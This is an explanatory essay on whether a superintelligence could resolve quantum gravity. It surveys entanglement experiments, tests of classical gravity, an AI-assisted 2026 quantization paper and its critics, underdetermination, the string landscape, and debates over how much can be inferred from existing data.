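| Object | Superposition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two atoms, 100 micrometres apart | 100 nanometres wide | Can last several minutes, but entanglement would take longer than the age of the universe |
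| Sapphire resonator with about 10^17 atoms | A few attometres (10^-18 m) wide | Achieved, but far too narrow to affect its gravity noticeably |
| Two 50-micrometre lead spheres, 100 micrometres apart | 100 nanometres wide | Entanglement would take 10 milliseconds, but nobody has made such a superposition |

Physicists are also trying to measure the gravity of smaller and smaller objects. The smallest so far is a 90-milligram gold sphere, about ten billion times as heavy as one of Bose's diamonds.

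The design has become less extreme since 2017. In *White paper*, Bose, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) ask for superpositions of only 1 to 20 micrometres, lasting 0.1 to 1 second. To make up for this, the masses would be only 30 to 50 micrometres apart. At that distance, electrical forces would swamp gravity unless experimenters put something like a conducting screen between the masses.

The white paper concentrates on vibration. For a superposition 10 micrometres wide that lasts one second, random accelerations at frequencies of 1 to 10 hertz must stay well below 10^-15 metres per second squared per square root of a hertz, the usual unit for such noise. Traffic, wind and small earthquakes shake the apparatus at these frequencies. The moving ground and air also change the gravitational pull on the masses, which no suspension can block. The designers of the next large gravitational-wave detectors,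 the Einstein Telescope and Cosmic Explorer, face much the same problem.

### Could classical gravity entangle them too?

The 2017 proposals rely on a theorem that two separate quantum objects can't become entangled if people only act on each one locally and send classical messages between them. A classical gravitational field could carry only classical messages. So if gravity entangles the diamonds, and if it acts through a field that passes from one to the other, the field must be quantum.

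Aziz and Howl disputed this in *Classical theories of gravity produce entanglement* (*Nature*, 2025). They argued that the theorem leaves out quantum field theory, in which matter is also a field. They said that even classical gravity can cause "virtual" particles of matter to pass between the two objects, and that these particles can carry quantum information.

Aziz and Howl's classical effect would be far too small to matter for Bose's diamonds. Their formula gives about 10^-25 for masses of 10^-14 kg, compared with a phase of about 0.6 from quantum gravity. But at a fixed distance and time, doubling the mass multiplies the quantum gravity effect by four and the classical one by about a hundred. Aziz and Howl conclude that near the Planck mass, about a fiftieth of a milligram, entanglement alone would no longer be evidence of quantum gravity.

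Other physicists soon replied that the effect does not exist. Marletto, Oppenheim and colleagues (2025), in *Classical gravity cannot mediate entanglement*, found an inconsistency in the calculation. When Aziz and Howl calculated what happens without gravity, they dropped a term that lets matter travel between the objects, but they included it when they calculated what happens with gravity. Marletto and colleagues also show how an approximation can make particles look entangled when they aren't. Two operations that each act on one particle can't entangle the pair, but the result can look entangled if someone expands it as a series and keeps only some of the terms.

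Diósi (2025), in *No, classical gravity does not entangle quantized matter fields*, did an exact calculation without the series and found no entanglement. *Can Newtonian gravity produce quantum entanglement?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for two kinds of classical gravity. Tibau Vidal and Iyer (2026), in *Matter-Field Exchange Generates Entanglement, Not Classical Gravity*, attribute any entanglement to the exchange of matter, which experimenters could prevent with a barrier or by making the two objects from different materials.

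The critics have the stronger argument about this particular calculation, but *Gravity-induced entanglement is not a theory-independent witness of nonclassicality* (2025) makes a more general point that still holds. The theorem applies only if gravity carries the influence between the masses, and some theories drop that assumption. In one version of a model named after Diósi and Roger Penrose, the positions of matter are continuously measured and the results set a classical gravitational field, which can produce entanglement. Marletto and colleagues accept that such exotic mechanisms are possible, but expect them to produce different amounts of entanglement. Experimenters would therefore need to measure how the entanglement changes with mass and distance, not just whether it occurs.

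None of this has divided the people who want to do the experiment. Howl, Marletto and Diósi all signed the 2026 white paper.

If the diamonds become entangled as expected, physicists will have ruled out ordinary classical gravity, but they still will not know which quantum theory is right, because all the candidates should agree with the effective theory at such low energies. Aspelmeyer and Carney add that gravity might even emerge from the behaviour of unknown smaller constituents, as the properties of a liquid emerge from its atoms.

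### What if gravity stays classical?

Oppenheim, whose own theory keeps gravity classical, is one of the critics of Aziz and Howl. Quanta Magazine's *The Physicist Who Bets That Gravity Can't Be Quantized* (2023) describes a bet he made at 5,000-to-1 odds with Geoff Penington, a string theorist, and Carlo Rovelli, a founder of loop quantum gravity.

Physicists long assumed that a classical gravitational field could not interact consistently with quantum matter. If a particle were in a superposition of two places and its gravity were classical and perfectly predictable, someone could measure the field, work out where the particle was and so destroy the superposition. Oppenheim's theory avoids this by making gravity slightly random, so that measuring the field reveals the particle's position only gradually.

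This leads to a trade-off. If the random noise is weak, the field gives away the particle's position quickly, and superpositions can't last. If superpositions last a long time, the noise has to be strong. Roughly,

(rate at which superpositions decay) × (strength of the noise) ≥ a fixed minimum

Experimenters can therefore test the theory by narrowing the range of noise it allows. Showing that superpositions last sets a minimum for the noise, and showing that gravity is steady sets a maximum. If the two limits meet, no amount of noise fits both results and the theory is wrong.

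In *Postquantum gravity*, a status update from October, Oppenheim (2026) says that there is still a gap between the minimum and maximum noise that experiments allow. Laboratories have kept large molecules in superposition, which sets the minimum. Gravitational-wave detectors set a maximum, because the noise in the latest version of the theory includes random gravitational waves, and the detectors have not found any such background. Measurements by LISA Pathfinder, a spacecraft that monitored two freely floating metal cubes, also limit the noise. Instruments built for other purposes have lowered the maximum by at least 15 orders of magnitude compared with the first models. UCL's *New Theory Seeks to Unite Einstein’s Gravity with Quantum Mechanics* describes another test, weighing an object very precisely to see whether its weight fluctuates.

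The theory has some attractions. Oppenheim says that in the theory, information is lost in black holes, so there is no information paradox, and superpositions end by themselves, so there is no measurement problem. The claim that the noise could explain dark matter is much weaker. In an earlier part of the update, Oppenheim calls it "more of an intriguing possible mechanism, rather than a result".

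Finding gravitational entanglement would refute Oppenheim's theory, as he accepts. Failing to find it would be much weaker evidence, since a little stray gas or vibration would also prevent it. The noise tests may give a clear answer sooner, because they don't require anyone to put two heavy objects in superposition. But if they rule out Oppenheim's theory, a different classical theory might survive.

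### Effects that add up over billions of years

Astronomers can't produce Planck-scale energies either, but they can observe light that has travelled for most of the age of the universe. Some theorists have suggested that space is grainy at the Planck length and that this slows high-energy light very slightly. In the simplest version, light of energy E loses a fraction E/E_P of its speed, where E_P is the Planck energy.

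On 10 May 2009, the Fermi space telescope recorded a burst of gamma rays that had been travelling for about 7.3 billion years. One photon had an energy of 31 GeV. If quantum gravity slows high-energy photons in the simplest way proposed, this one would have travelled slower than light of low energy by a fraction of about 2.5 × 10^-18. Over the whole journey, that would delay it by about 0.6 seconds, or about one second allowing for the expansion of the universe. The photon arrived less than 0.9 seconds after the burst began. The Fermi team concluded that any such effect must be weaker than the simplest version predicts. In 2024 physicists at LHAASO, an observatory in China, used a much brighter burst to make the limit about ten times stricter.

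These are real tests at the Planck scale, and they cost very little compared with a collider. But they test only theories in which the speed of light depends on energy, which most versions of string theory and asymptotic safety do not require. The result also depends heavily on how the speed varies with energy. If the fraction of speed lost were (E/E_P)², the 31 GeV photon would have been late by only about 10^-18 seconds, which is too little to detect.

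The early universe may hold other evidence. Many cosmologists think that a very rapid early expansion stretched quantum fluctuations of gravity into waves that still fill space. Aspelmeyer and Carney caution that even if astronomers find these waves, a classical random process could explain them. Certain patterns from that time could in principle rule out a classical origin.

### Ideas or apparatus?

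The main obstacle to the entanglement experiment and Tobar's vibrating bar is the apparatus. Physicists know what they want to build and what result to expect, but they can't yet isolate heavy objects well enough. Better ideas could make this easier, as they did when Bose's group found a way to work with smaller superpositions. Aspelmeyer and Carney say the remaining hurdles seem "more technical than fundamental", so a superintelligence might well find a simpler design. Someone would still have to build it and track down stray forces, which would take time.

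No known idea comes close to providing what a collider would need to test quantum gravity. Physicists also need a new idea before they can prove that gravitational waves consist of gravitons, because nobody knows how to make a detector absorb enough of them. Dyson's arguments suggest that there may be no such idea.

Oppenheim's theory is the best example of an idea making a test possible. Once theorists had worked out the trade-off, measurements made for other reasons became evidence about whether gravity is quantum. More precise instruments would narrow the remaining range, and so would better calculations of the theory's predictions. Oppenheim says AI no longer needs much guidance with such calculations, though it sometimes still gets them "very wrong".

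A lack of ideas limits astrophysical tests more than other kinds. Telescopes have already recorded many distant bursts of light, but few theories of quantum gravity make a definite prediction about them. For example, physicists still disagree about whether loop quantum gravity implies that the speed of light depends on its energy. If someone could derive the answer, and the effect were large enough, astronomers could check it against existing recordings.

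## Could reasoning alone settle quantum gravity?

A superintelligence might show by reasoning alone that very few theories of quantum gravity are consistent. That would be a great advance, but it would not establish that nature follows any of them, because all such reasoning starts from assumptions about nature. The result would be only as convincing as the experimental support for those assumptions.

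One ambitious attempt to solve quantum gravity with AI's help, in November 2026, ran into mathematical difficulties well before anyone could compare it with observations.

### A proposal from a physicist and GPT-6 Astra

*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a quantum theory of gravity in four dimensions. Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works at OpenAI, developed several of the paper's calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months. The work took about 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The theory covers gravity without matter, so even if it succeeds it will not be a theory of everything.

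Its basic building block is a region called a causal diamond, which is defined by two events, one later than the other. The diamond contains every place and time that the first event can influence and that can influence the second. Its boundary consists of two cones of light, one spreading out from the first event and the other converging on the second, which meet at a surface called the corner.

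The geometry of spacetime determines where light goes, but in quantum gravity that geometry fluctuates. In atdotde's *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), a physics blogger asked Claude how anyone can then say where the diamond is. Claude answered that the diamond isn't fixed in advance. Each possible spacetime has its own light cones, and the theory includes only combinations of a spacetime and a boundary in which light rays form the boundary.

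Light cones make the problem easier. In general relativity, physicists can't choose the starting state of the gravitational field freely, because it has to satisfy equations called constraints. On a light cone, these become equations along each ray, which physicists can solve exactly. This leaves the two kinds of gravitational wave that can cross each ray, plus some information about the corner. Chandrasekaran applies the rules of quantum mechanics to these quantities, then builds larger regions by joining diamonds and adding up the contributions from every quantum state their shared boundary could have.

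The main claim is that these sums are finite. In principle, the infinities in the usual loop corrections could come from expanding the answer in powers of G, and not from gravity itself. A simple integral (not one from the paper) shows how:

∫₁^∞ dk / [k(1 + gk)] = ln(1 + 1/g)

If g is 0.01, the answer is about 4.6. But if the integral is first expanded in powers of g, the leading term is the integral of 1/k, which is infinite, and the later terms diverge even faster. Chandrasekaran finds something similar when a pair of gravitons appears and disappears. The full formula gives a finite answer, but its expansion in powers of G does not.

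The paper also argues that a diamond of limited size has only finitely many independent quantum states. It measures size with a "gravitational clock", which records how far light travels from near the diamond's first tip to the corner, averaged over the rays. Gravitational waves increase the reading, so capping it also limits how much gravitational radiation the diamond can hold. If the number of states is finite, the area of the corner can take only discrete values. Chandrasekaran then obtains the standard entropy of a black hole and a small correction that the string theorist Ashoke Sen had calculated by another method.

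### What the critics found

Oppenheim, whose own theory of classical gravity is a rival, responded to the paper within a day or so. He called Chandrasekaran a serious physicist and thought the classical part looked sound, but said the paper "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity".

Many of his objections apply to any attempt to turn a classical theory into a quantum one. In classical physics, position x times momentum p equals p times x. In quantum mechanics the order matters, because xp − px = iħ. The classical quantity x²p² could therefore become either xp²x or the average of x²p² and p²x². These two versions differ by ħ², and the classical theory doesn't determine which is right. For gravity, such choices can lead to different theories.

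Oppenheim suggests three quick checks for any proposed theory of quantum gravity, and thinks this one passes none of them.

| Check | Oppenheim's objection |
|---|---|
| Does it give the right black hole entropy by counting quantum states? | Chandrasekaran uses an older argument that does not count them, and the proof that their number is finite assumes what it sets out to show |
| Does it have the symmetry of general relativity, so that predictions don't depend on the choice of coordinates? | Chandrasekaran imposes this as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies the axioms |
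| Does it reduce to general relativity in the classical limit? | The argument needs an energy operator that Chandrasekaran never constructs |

Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and judge how the paper dealt with each. They judged that, of 21 obstacles, the paper solved one, sidestepped seven, assumed away six and did not mention the other seven. He had not checked every detail, so the exact count means little, but he knows the subject well enough to be confident of the general conclusion.

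Mogni (2026), in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*, examines the claim that a diamond has finitely many states. The claim could fail if there are no states below the clock's upper limit, or if there are infinitely many.

There might be no state that satisfies an upper limit on the clock's reading, because a quantum field fluctuates even in its calmest state, and the fluctuations raise the reading. Mogni studied a simplified version of the clock and found that its lowest possible reading increased without bound as the calculation included fluctuations over shorter and shorter distances. If the full clock behaved the same way, any upper limit would exclude every state.

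The argument against infinitely many states has a different problem. It requires a certain sum over the states to be finite, but in the simplest case the sum just counts them:

1 + 1 + 1 + … = number of independent states

Assuming that the sum is finite is therefore the same as assuming the conclusion. Oppenheim had made essentially the same complaint.

Mogni has not shown that the claim is false, because the full clock may behave better than the simplified one. The comment leaves this open. The comment also describes another simplified clock that allows infinitely many states below almost any limit, but some of the states used to prove this would give enormous readings on the full classical clock.

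The paper's 4 December version has a discussion of open questions that the first version lacked. There, Chandrasekaran claims "strong evidence" that allowed states exist, but accepts that one step in a fully rigorous proof "remains to be done". Chandrasekaran also leaves open whether a different order of operators would change the predictions, and whether imposing the constraints after applying quantum mechanics, instead of before, would give the same theory. Both are among the problems Oppenheim raised. Chandrasekaran has not yet calculated how two gravitons scatter off each other, which the paper describes as an important test.

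Better mathematics could answer all of these questions, so the paper's difficulties are poor evidence about what a superintelligence could do. A stronger system might complete the proof or show that it cannot work.

A superintelligence might have to discover some of the known difficulties for itself, though. Oppenheim says that physicists rarely admit the problems with their own approaches in public and instead discuss them "over lunch". A model that learns from published papers would miss much of this. Oppenheim wants researchers in every approach to publish a list of its obstacles, as he has done for his own.

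### What a proof checker can certify

Oppenheim contrasts the paper with AI's recent results in mathematics, such as its proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can check such results in Lean, the language OpenAI used for its Yang–Mills proof, but he says there is "nothing like that for physics".

Lean checks that a conclusion follows from axioms and definitions, but this cannot settle a question about nature. For example, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in Euclid's geometry and to more than that on the surface of a sphere. Lean would accept a correct proof of either statement, because each follows from its own axioms. Astronomers had to take measurements to learn which geometry describes the space around the Sun. In 1919 they found that starlight passing the Sun bends by about the amount that Einstein's theory of curved spacetime predicts.

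A proof checker could still be very useful in quantum gravity. If someone translated Chandrasekaran's argument into Lean, the finite sum would have to be either proved or explicitly assumed, which would end the dispute about circular reasoning. But the translation would be hard, because physicists often argue from estimates and approximations that Lean would not accept as proofs.

Physicists would also have to agree on the definitions. When experts checked the Yang–Mills proof, they could compare its definitions with the standard ones for a theory that decades of experiments already supported. Quantum gravity has no such standard. A perfect proof would establish something like "if gravity obeys these axioms, a causal diamond has finitely many states", and physicists would then have to find out whether gravity obeys them.

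### Too many theories

Data would normally decide between rival sets of axioms, but the available data may fit too many theories. In *The FERMIACC*, Agrawal, Craig and colleagues (2026) argue that physicists have "altogether too many" theories that agree with the data. They say that an "AI Einstein", which many people hope will work out the laws of nature "through compute alone", will not solve most problems in particle physics. They are not sceptical of AI in general, since the same paper introduces a set of AI agents for particle theory.

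Very heavy particles hardly affect experiments at low energies. An unknown particle of mass M changes the result of an experiment at energy E by a fraction of roughly (E/M)². A measurement at 1,000 GeV with an accuracy of one part in a million would therefore reveal a new particle only if its mass were below about a million GeV. Theorists could add one heavier particle or fifty, with any masses between that limit and the Planck scale, and every version of the theory would agree with the measurement.

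Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that several incompatible theories fit all the available data. Its effect is easy to see in Bayes's rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between theories A and B:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

If both theories predict the data equally well, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. A superintelligence could calculate the predictions perfectly and still have no more reason than before to prefer A. Inventing theories C, D and E would give physicists more options but wouldn't help them decide which is right.

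Even Chandrasekaran points out that two quantum theories of gravity might both give finite answers and reduce to general relativity, yet still "predict different probabilities for the same measurement".

Physicists have sometimes chosen well between theories that fitted the data equally. In the nineteenth century they thought that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it by sending light along two perpendicular arms and back. If each arm has length L and the Earth moves at speed v along one of them, the round trips should take

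- (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²) along the direction of motion
- (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²) across it

Michelson and Morley found no difference. Hendrik Lorentz explained this by proposing that objects moving through the ether shrink in the direction of travel by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), which makes the two times equal. At the Earth's speed around the Sun, the shrinkage is about five parts in a billion. In 1905, Einstein dropped the ether and started from the principles that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving steadily and that everyone measures the same speed of light.

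Djajadikerta notes that the two theories at first explained the known data about equally well, but Einstein's proved far more fruitful, leading to the equivalence of mass and energy and later to general relativity. Physicists came to prefer it though no experiment had ruled out every version of the ether. This suggests that a superintelligence with excellent judgement might also pick the right theory from several that fit the data.

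But Einstein's theory was valuable partly because it made new predictions that people could test and use. A theory of quantum gravity might not make any for a long time. Judgements based on simplicity alone have often been wrong. Djajadikerta gives the example of J.J. Thomson's "plum pudding" atom, a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it. The model was simple and matched what was known, until experiments showed that the positive charge sits in a tiny nucleus.

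The right theory may also be one that nobody has thought of. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that this is usually the case in science. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when the evidence gave at least as much support to one they hadn't thought of. In 1800, for example, general relativity would have fitted everything astronomers knew about the planets as well as Newton's law did, but nobody could have proposed it.

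Stanford's argument rests on the record of human scientists, so it applies less clearly to a superintelligence, which might think of most of the alternative theories that people miss. That would be a real advantage, but physicists would still need a way to choose between those theories.

### How far can consistency go?

The strongest reply to underdetermination is that most of these rival theories may be inconsistent once they include gravity. A theory of quantum gravity has to agree with general relativity at low energies, keep all probabilities between zero and one, and prevent effects from coming before their causes. Fifty years of attempts have shown how hard it is to meet all these requirements at every energy, and perhaps only one theory can.

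Agrawal and colleagues expect pure reasoning to solve some problems, where existing data, thought experiments and consistency conditions together leave a single answer. They allow that quantum gravity might be one of these problems even if working out the list of heavy particles isn't, since theories with different particles could still share the same quantum theory of gravity.

Arguments from consistency have an impressive record. In the 1960s Steven Weinberg showed that if gravitons exist and obey relativity and quantum mechanics, they must pull equally on every form of energy. Einstein had reached this central principle of general relativity by a different route. In 1977 Benjamin Lee, Chris Quigg and Harry Thacker studied how W bosons scatter off each other and found that without a Higgs boson lighter than about 1,000 GeV, the standard calculation would give probabilities above 100% at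 high enough energies. Physicists therefore knew before they built the LHC that it should find either the Higgs boson or something else new.

More recent work applies the same approach to string theory. In 1968 Gabriele Veneziano guessed a formula for how particles scatter, and physicists only later realised that it described strings. In suitable units, the modern version is

A(s, t) = Γ(−s) Γ(−t) / Γ(1 − s − t)

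Here s depends on the energy of the collision, t depends on how much the particles change direction, and Γ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The formula becomes infinite when s is 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each of these values corresponds to particles the collision can create, so the theory contains an endless series of particles with evenly spaced squared masses, and these particles are the different vibrations of a string.

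In *Strings from Almost Nothing* (2025), Clifford Cheung, Grant Remmen and colleagues derived this string theory formula and its counterpart for gravitons without assuming that strings exist. Roughly, they assumed that the probability of a violent collision falls faster than any power of the energy as the energy rises, and that the formula equals zero in as few places as possible.

The result is striking because the derivation did not assume strings. But a theory of quantum gravity could be consistent without satisfying the derivation's assumptions. Physicists know that something has to stop the probability of graviton collisions from growing, but that probability need not fall as steeply as Cheung and colleagues assume. If asymptotic safety is right, for example, the growth would stop in a different way. The derivation also covers only the first approximation, in which particles interact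 weakly, while quantum gravity is hardest to understand where they interact strongly.

Consistency also leaves many facts about nature undecided. The Standard Model has three copies of each kind of matter particle, but a version with only one would be equally consistent. Physicists in 1930 therefore could not have deduced from what they knew that the muon, a heavier copy of the electron, exists.

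A superintelligence could take this approach much further. It might prove that any theory with a short list of properties must be string theory. Physicists could then test those properties, even if they could not test string theory directly. For example, if one property were that light's speed never depends on its energy, telescopes that record distant gamma-ray bursts would already be testing it. But the results would support string theory only to the extent that they covered the whole list.

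### Would a failed search be evidence?

The philosopher Richard Dawid argues that physicists can have good reason to trust a theory before they test it. In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), he points out that many talented people have looked for another theory that unifies gravity with the other forces and have not found one that works as well. Their failure suggests that few such theories exist, and therefore that string theory is more likely to be correct. In 2015 Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger used probability theory to show that a failed search can count as evidence in this way.

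How much it counts depends on how good the search was. Suppose a physicist initially thinks there is a 20% chance that string theory is the only theory that meets the requirements. If it is, a search for others is certain to fail. If it isn't, the search might still fail because the alternatives are hard to find. Call the chance of this f. After a failed search, the probability that string theory is the only one becomes

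0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8f)

| Chance that the search misses an existing alternative (f) | Probability, after a failed search, that there is no alternative |
|---|---|
| 90% | 22% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 1% | 96% |

If people usually miss the alternatives to a theory, as Stanford's historical cases suggest, their failure to find one hardly changes the probability that the theory is true. The same failure by a superintelligence that rarely missed anything would be very strong evidence for the theory, so Dawid's argument could become much more powerful than it is today.

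Physicists would first need to know f. Hassabis's proposed test with the physics of 1910 would help them estimate it. If the system passed that test and several similar historical ones, physicists would have reason to think it rarely misses a good theory. A system trained on modern papers might seem just as brilliant but share the blind spots of the people who wrote them, and running a thousand copies of it would not amount to a thousand independent searches.

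The search must also include the correct theory. If gravity is classical, as Oppenheim proposes, even a perfect search through quantum theories of gravity would miss it. String theory best satisfies the requirement that a theory unify all the forces. Many physicists hope for such unification, but the forces may not be unified in nature. Supporters of loop quantum gravity do not accept unification as a requirement, so they do not agree that string theory has no alternatives.

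A superintelligence might also quickly find ten consistent theories that nobody had thought of, which would make string theory look less likely than it does now. Dawid's argument gives physicists a reason to search for such theories, but not to expect a particular result.

Dawid does not claim that such arguments can replace experiments, and he thinks their reliability depends on a record of success. One success was the discovery of the Higgs boson, which most particle physicists had expected for decades. But many of them also expected the LHC to find the particles required by Witten's solution to the hierarchy problem, and it has not. Given this mixed record, a failed search for alternatives to a theory can make the theory more credible but cannot establish it.

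### Finding our universe in string theory

Even if physicists became convinced that string theory was correct, they would still have to find the solution that describes our universe. A common estimate is that the extra dimensions and the fields that wind through them allow about 10^500 solutions, and a 2015 calculation gave 10^272,000 for one family alone. Each solution has its own cosmological constant, particles and forces.

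Frederik Denef and Michael Douglas asked in 2006 how hard the search would be. They used a simplified model by Raphael Bousso and Joseph Polchinski, in which the cosmological constant is roughly

Λ = Λ₀ + q₁²n₁² + q₂²n₂² + …

Λ₀ is a large negative number, the q's are fixed, and the n's are whole numbers that give the amount of each field that winds through the extra dimensions. In the units physicists use here, the measured value of Λ is about 10^-120. The task is to choose n's that cancel Λ₀ almost perfectly.

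This is like choosing weights from a box so they add up to an exact total. It is easy with six weights, but each extra weight doubles the number of combinations, and 400 weights have about 10^120. Denef and Douglas proved that finding a suitable Λ in this model is "NP-complete". This means anyone can quickly check a proposed answer, but no known method quickly finds one in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

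If only one in 10^120 solutions of string theory has a small enough cosmological constant, a computer that tried 10^50 solutions a second would need about 10^52 times the age of the universe to find one by trial and error. Greater intelligence would not make this kind of search feasible. Denef and Douglas concluded that even with compelling evidence for string theory, physicists might never find the solution that describes our universe.

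But the proof concerns the hardest cases, and typical ones may be much easier. In 2017 Ning Bao, Bousso and colleagues used methods far better than trial and error to find a solution with a cosmological constant of about 10^-120 in an artificial model with a billion fields and random values. A superintelligence might find even better methods, or discover that real string theory has patterns that the simplified models leave out.

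Finding a solution with the right Λ would not end the search, because about 10^380 of the 10^500 solutions would have a suitable Λ if the values are spread fairly evenly. Physicists could use the measured constants of the Standard Model to rule out more. But even if they knew all two dozen or so constants to ten digits, which they do not, more than 10^100 solutions could remain. Calculating the constants is also a serious obstacle, since nobody can work out Λ for a realistic solution to anything like 120 digits.

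Physicists might be able to test string theory without finding the exact solution that describes our universe. If a superintelligence proved that every solution resembling our universe shares some measurable feature, experimenters could look for that feature. The best-known shared feature is the series of heavy particles in Veneziano's formula, but in most versions of the theory they are far too heavy for any foreseeable collider to make.

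## How much could a superintelligence learn from data we already have?

Physicists have almost certainly not learned everything they could from existing measurements, and a superintelligence would probably learn more. But measurements can distinguish between two theories only if the theories predict measurably different results. For most theories of quantum gravity, the differences between predictions are far too small to detect in existing data.

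### Three frames of a falling apple

The strongest claim about how little data a superintelligence would need comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. In his short story *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), people on an Earth with an average IQ of 140 notice stars flickering in a pattern that carries about one bit a second. After a month and a half they have about four million bits, which form a picture of a world with different physics. Another picture arrives every ten years. By the fifth picture, physicists can predict almost exactly what it will show.

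Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would come up with general relativity and seriously consider it by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits to what can be learned from data. On average, one bit of data can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Repeated data add nothing, and neither do data uncorrelated with the thing in question. He thinks these limits are far above anything people have achieved.

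In 2023 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal published a long reply. Under Newton's law of gravity, masses attract each other, but the attraction between two falling apples is too weak to see on film. If each apple weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force is about 3 × 10^-12 newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. A film of them falling side by side therefore seems to count against the law, because the apples move downwards and not towards each other.

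To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the AI would have to assume an object out of view some 10^25 times heavier than anything in the film. Simpler explanations would fit equally well. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but he needed heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and a case to keep out draughts, and titotal says nobody does an experiment like that by accident.

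Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's would be much harder still. Near the Earth's surface, the two typically differ by a fraction of about

GM / (c²R) ≈ 7 × 10^-10

where M and R are the Earth's mass and radius. Between the first and third frames of an ordinary webcam film, an apple falls about two centimetres. The difference over that distance is about 10^-11 metres, which is less than the width of an atom, while one pixel might cover a millimetre. The AI would also have to estimate the strength of gravity from the same film, which would hide most of even this difference.

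Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different things. Yudkowsky says that the AI would think of general relativity, while titotal mostly shows that it would have no reason to believe it. An AI with enough computing power could list every short set of equations, including Einstein's. But Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner halves the weight it gives a theory for each extra bit needed to write it down. If general relativity needed 50 more bits than Newton's theory (an invented figure), it would start out about 10^15 times less likely, and a film that both theories predict equally well would not change that ratio.

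A real superintelligence would have far more data than a film of an apple, as titotal points out. Like Einstein, it would have the results of centuries of experiments.

### What Einstein had to go on

*Einstein's Arrogance* (Yudkowsky, 2007) discusses a remark Einstein reportedly made about the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers tested whether the Sun's gravity bends starlight as general relativity predicts. Einstein said he would have felt sorry for the good Lord if the result had gone against the theory, because the theory was correct.

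Yudkowsky defends this confidence with a calculation. Each bit of evidence halves the number of candidate theories, so picking out one from 100 million takes about 27 bits. To find the right equations, Einstein must have had at least enough evidence to pick them out. It would be a strange coincidence if he had just enough to find them but too little to be confident in them.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists who think they have the right theory are wrong, so Einstein may simply have been lucky. Yudkowsky replied that Einstein had already been "lucky" once, with special relativity.

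Einstein's evidence was in fact substantial. He relied mainly on four things that physicists and astronomers had established:

- Objects of different materials fall at the same rate. In 1889 Loránd Eötvös had confirmed this to about one part in 20 million.
- The laws of electricity and light appear the same to everyone who moves steadily, which had led Einstein to special relativity.
- Newton's law predicts the motion of the planets very accurately, so a new theory had to give almost the same results.
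- Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's law predicts.

The first two gave Einstein principles that ruled out most possible equations. A commenter on *Einstein's Arrogance* lists requirements that leave almost no choice. For example, the equations must describe gravity using the geometry of spacetime and must not depend on the choice of coordinates. Another requirement is that empty space cannot be a source of gravity. That seemed obvious until astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which suggests that it is false.

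Mercury provided a direct test. The point where it comes closest to the Sun moves around the Sun by about 43 arcseconds a century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more than the pull of the other planets can explain. General relativity predicts an extra turn on each orbit of

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

where M is now the Sun's mass, a is the orbit's average radius (strictly, half its longest diameter) and e measures how stretched the orbit is. This comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

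Unlike other explanations, Einstein's formula could not be adjusted to fit, because every quantity in it was already known. One of the adjustable explanations came from the astronomer Asaph Hall, who showed in 1894 that gravity would produce the same effect if it weakened with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that Mercury's orbit had shown general relativity to be "clearly correct" before the 1919 eclipse. Scientists gave the orbit less weight because the measurements were older than the theory. The page describes discounting older evidence as a rule for people who might cheat or be misled by hindsight, and says a better reasoner would not need it.

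This is mostly right about the finished theory of November 1915. But the page also says the theory was first tested on new data after eight years, and the finished theory was tested in less than four. Eight years fits Einstein's first prediction of the bending of starlight, made in 1911, which was half the correct value. In 1913 he published equations that were also wrong. He and his friend Michele Besso calculated that the equations gave only 18 arcseconds for Mercury, but Einstein kept them for two more years.

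Einstein's confidence was therefore a poor guide before November 1915, which supports Hanson. But his mistakes also support Yudkowsky, because the data showing that the 1913 equations were wrong already existed, and a better reasoner might have found the right equations years earlier. It would still have needed the measurements by Eötvös and the astronomers.

### How many collisions would it take?

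Existing data could help with quantum gravity in the same way only if they contained an unexplained discrepancy like the 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit. The LHC has the largest collection of high-energy collisions, so it is a natural place to look for one.

Suppose that quantum gravity changes how often some kind of collision happens by a fraction ε. If physicists count N of these collisions, the change is about εN. Random variation in the count is about √N. To see the change above the noise, they need

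εN > √N, or N > 1/ε²

For quantum gravity, ε should be roughly the factor (E/E_P)² from the effective theory, where E is the collision energy and E_P the Planck energy. At the LHC's design energy this is about 1.3 × 10^-30, so N must be at least 6 × 10^59. By the end of 2025, about 4 × 10^16 collisions had taken place in each of the LHC's two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS. At a billion collisions a second, producing the remaining collisions would take more than 10^33 times the age of the universe.

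| Size of the effect | Collisions needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10^4 |
| One part in 100 million | 10^16, roughly the number so far in one detector |
| 10^-15 (if the effect were proportional to energy, not its square) | 10^30 |
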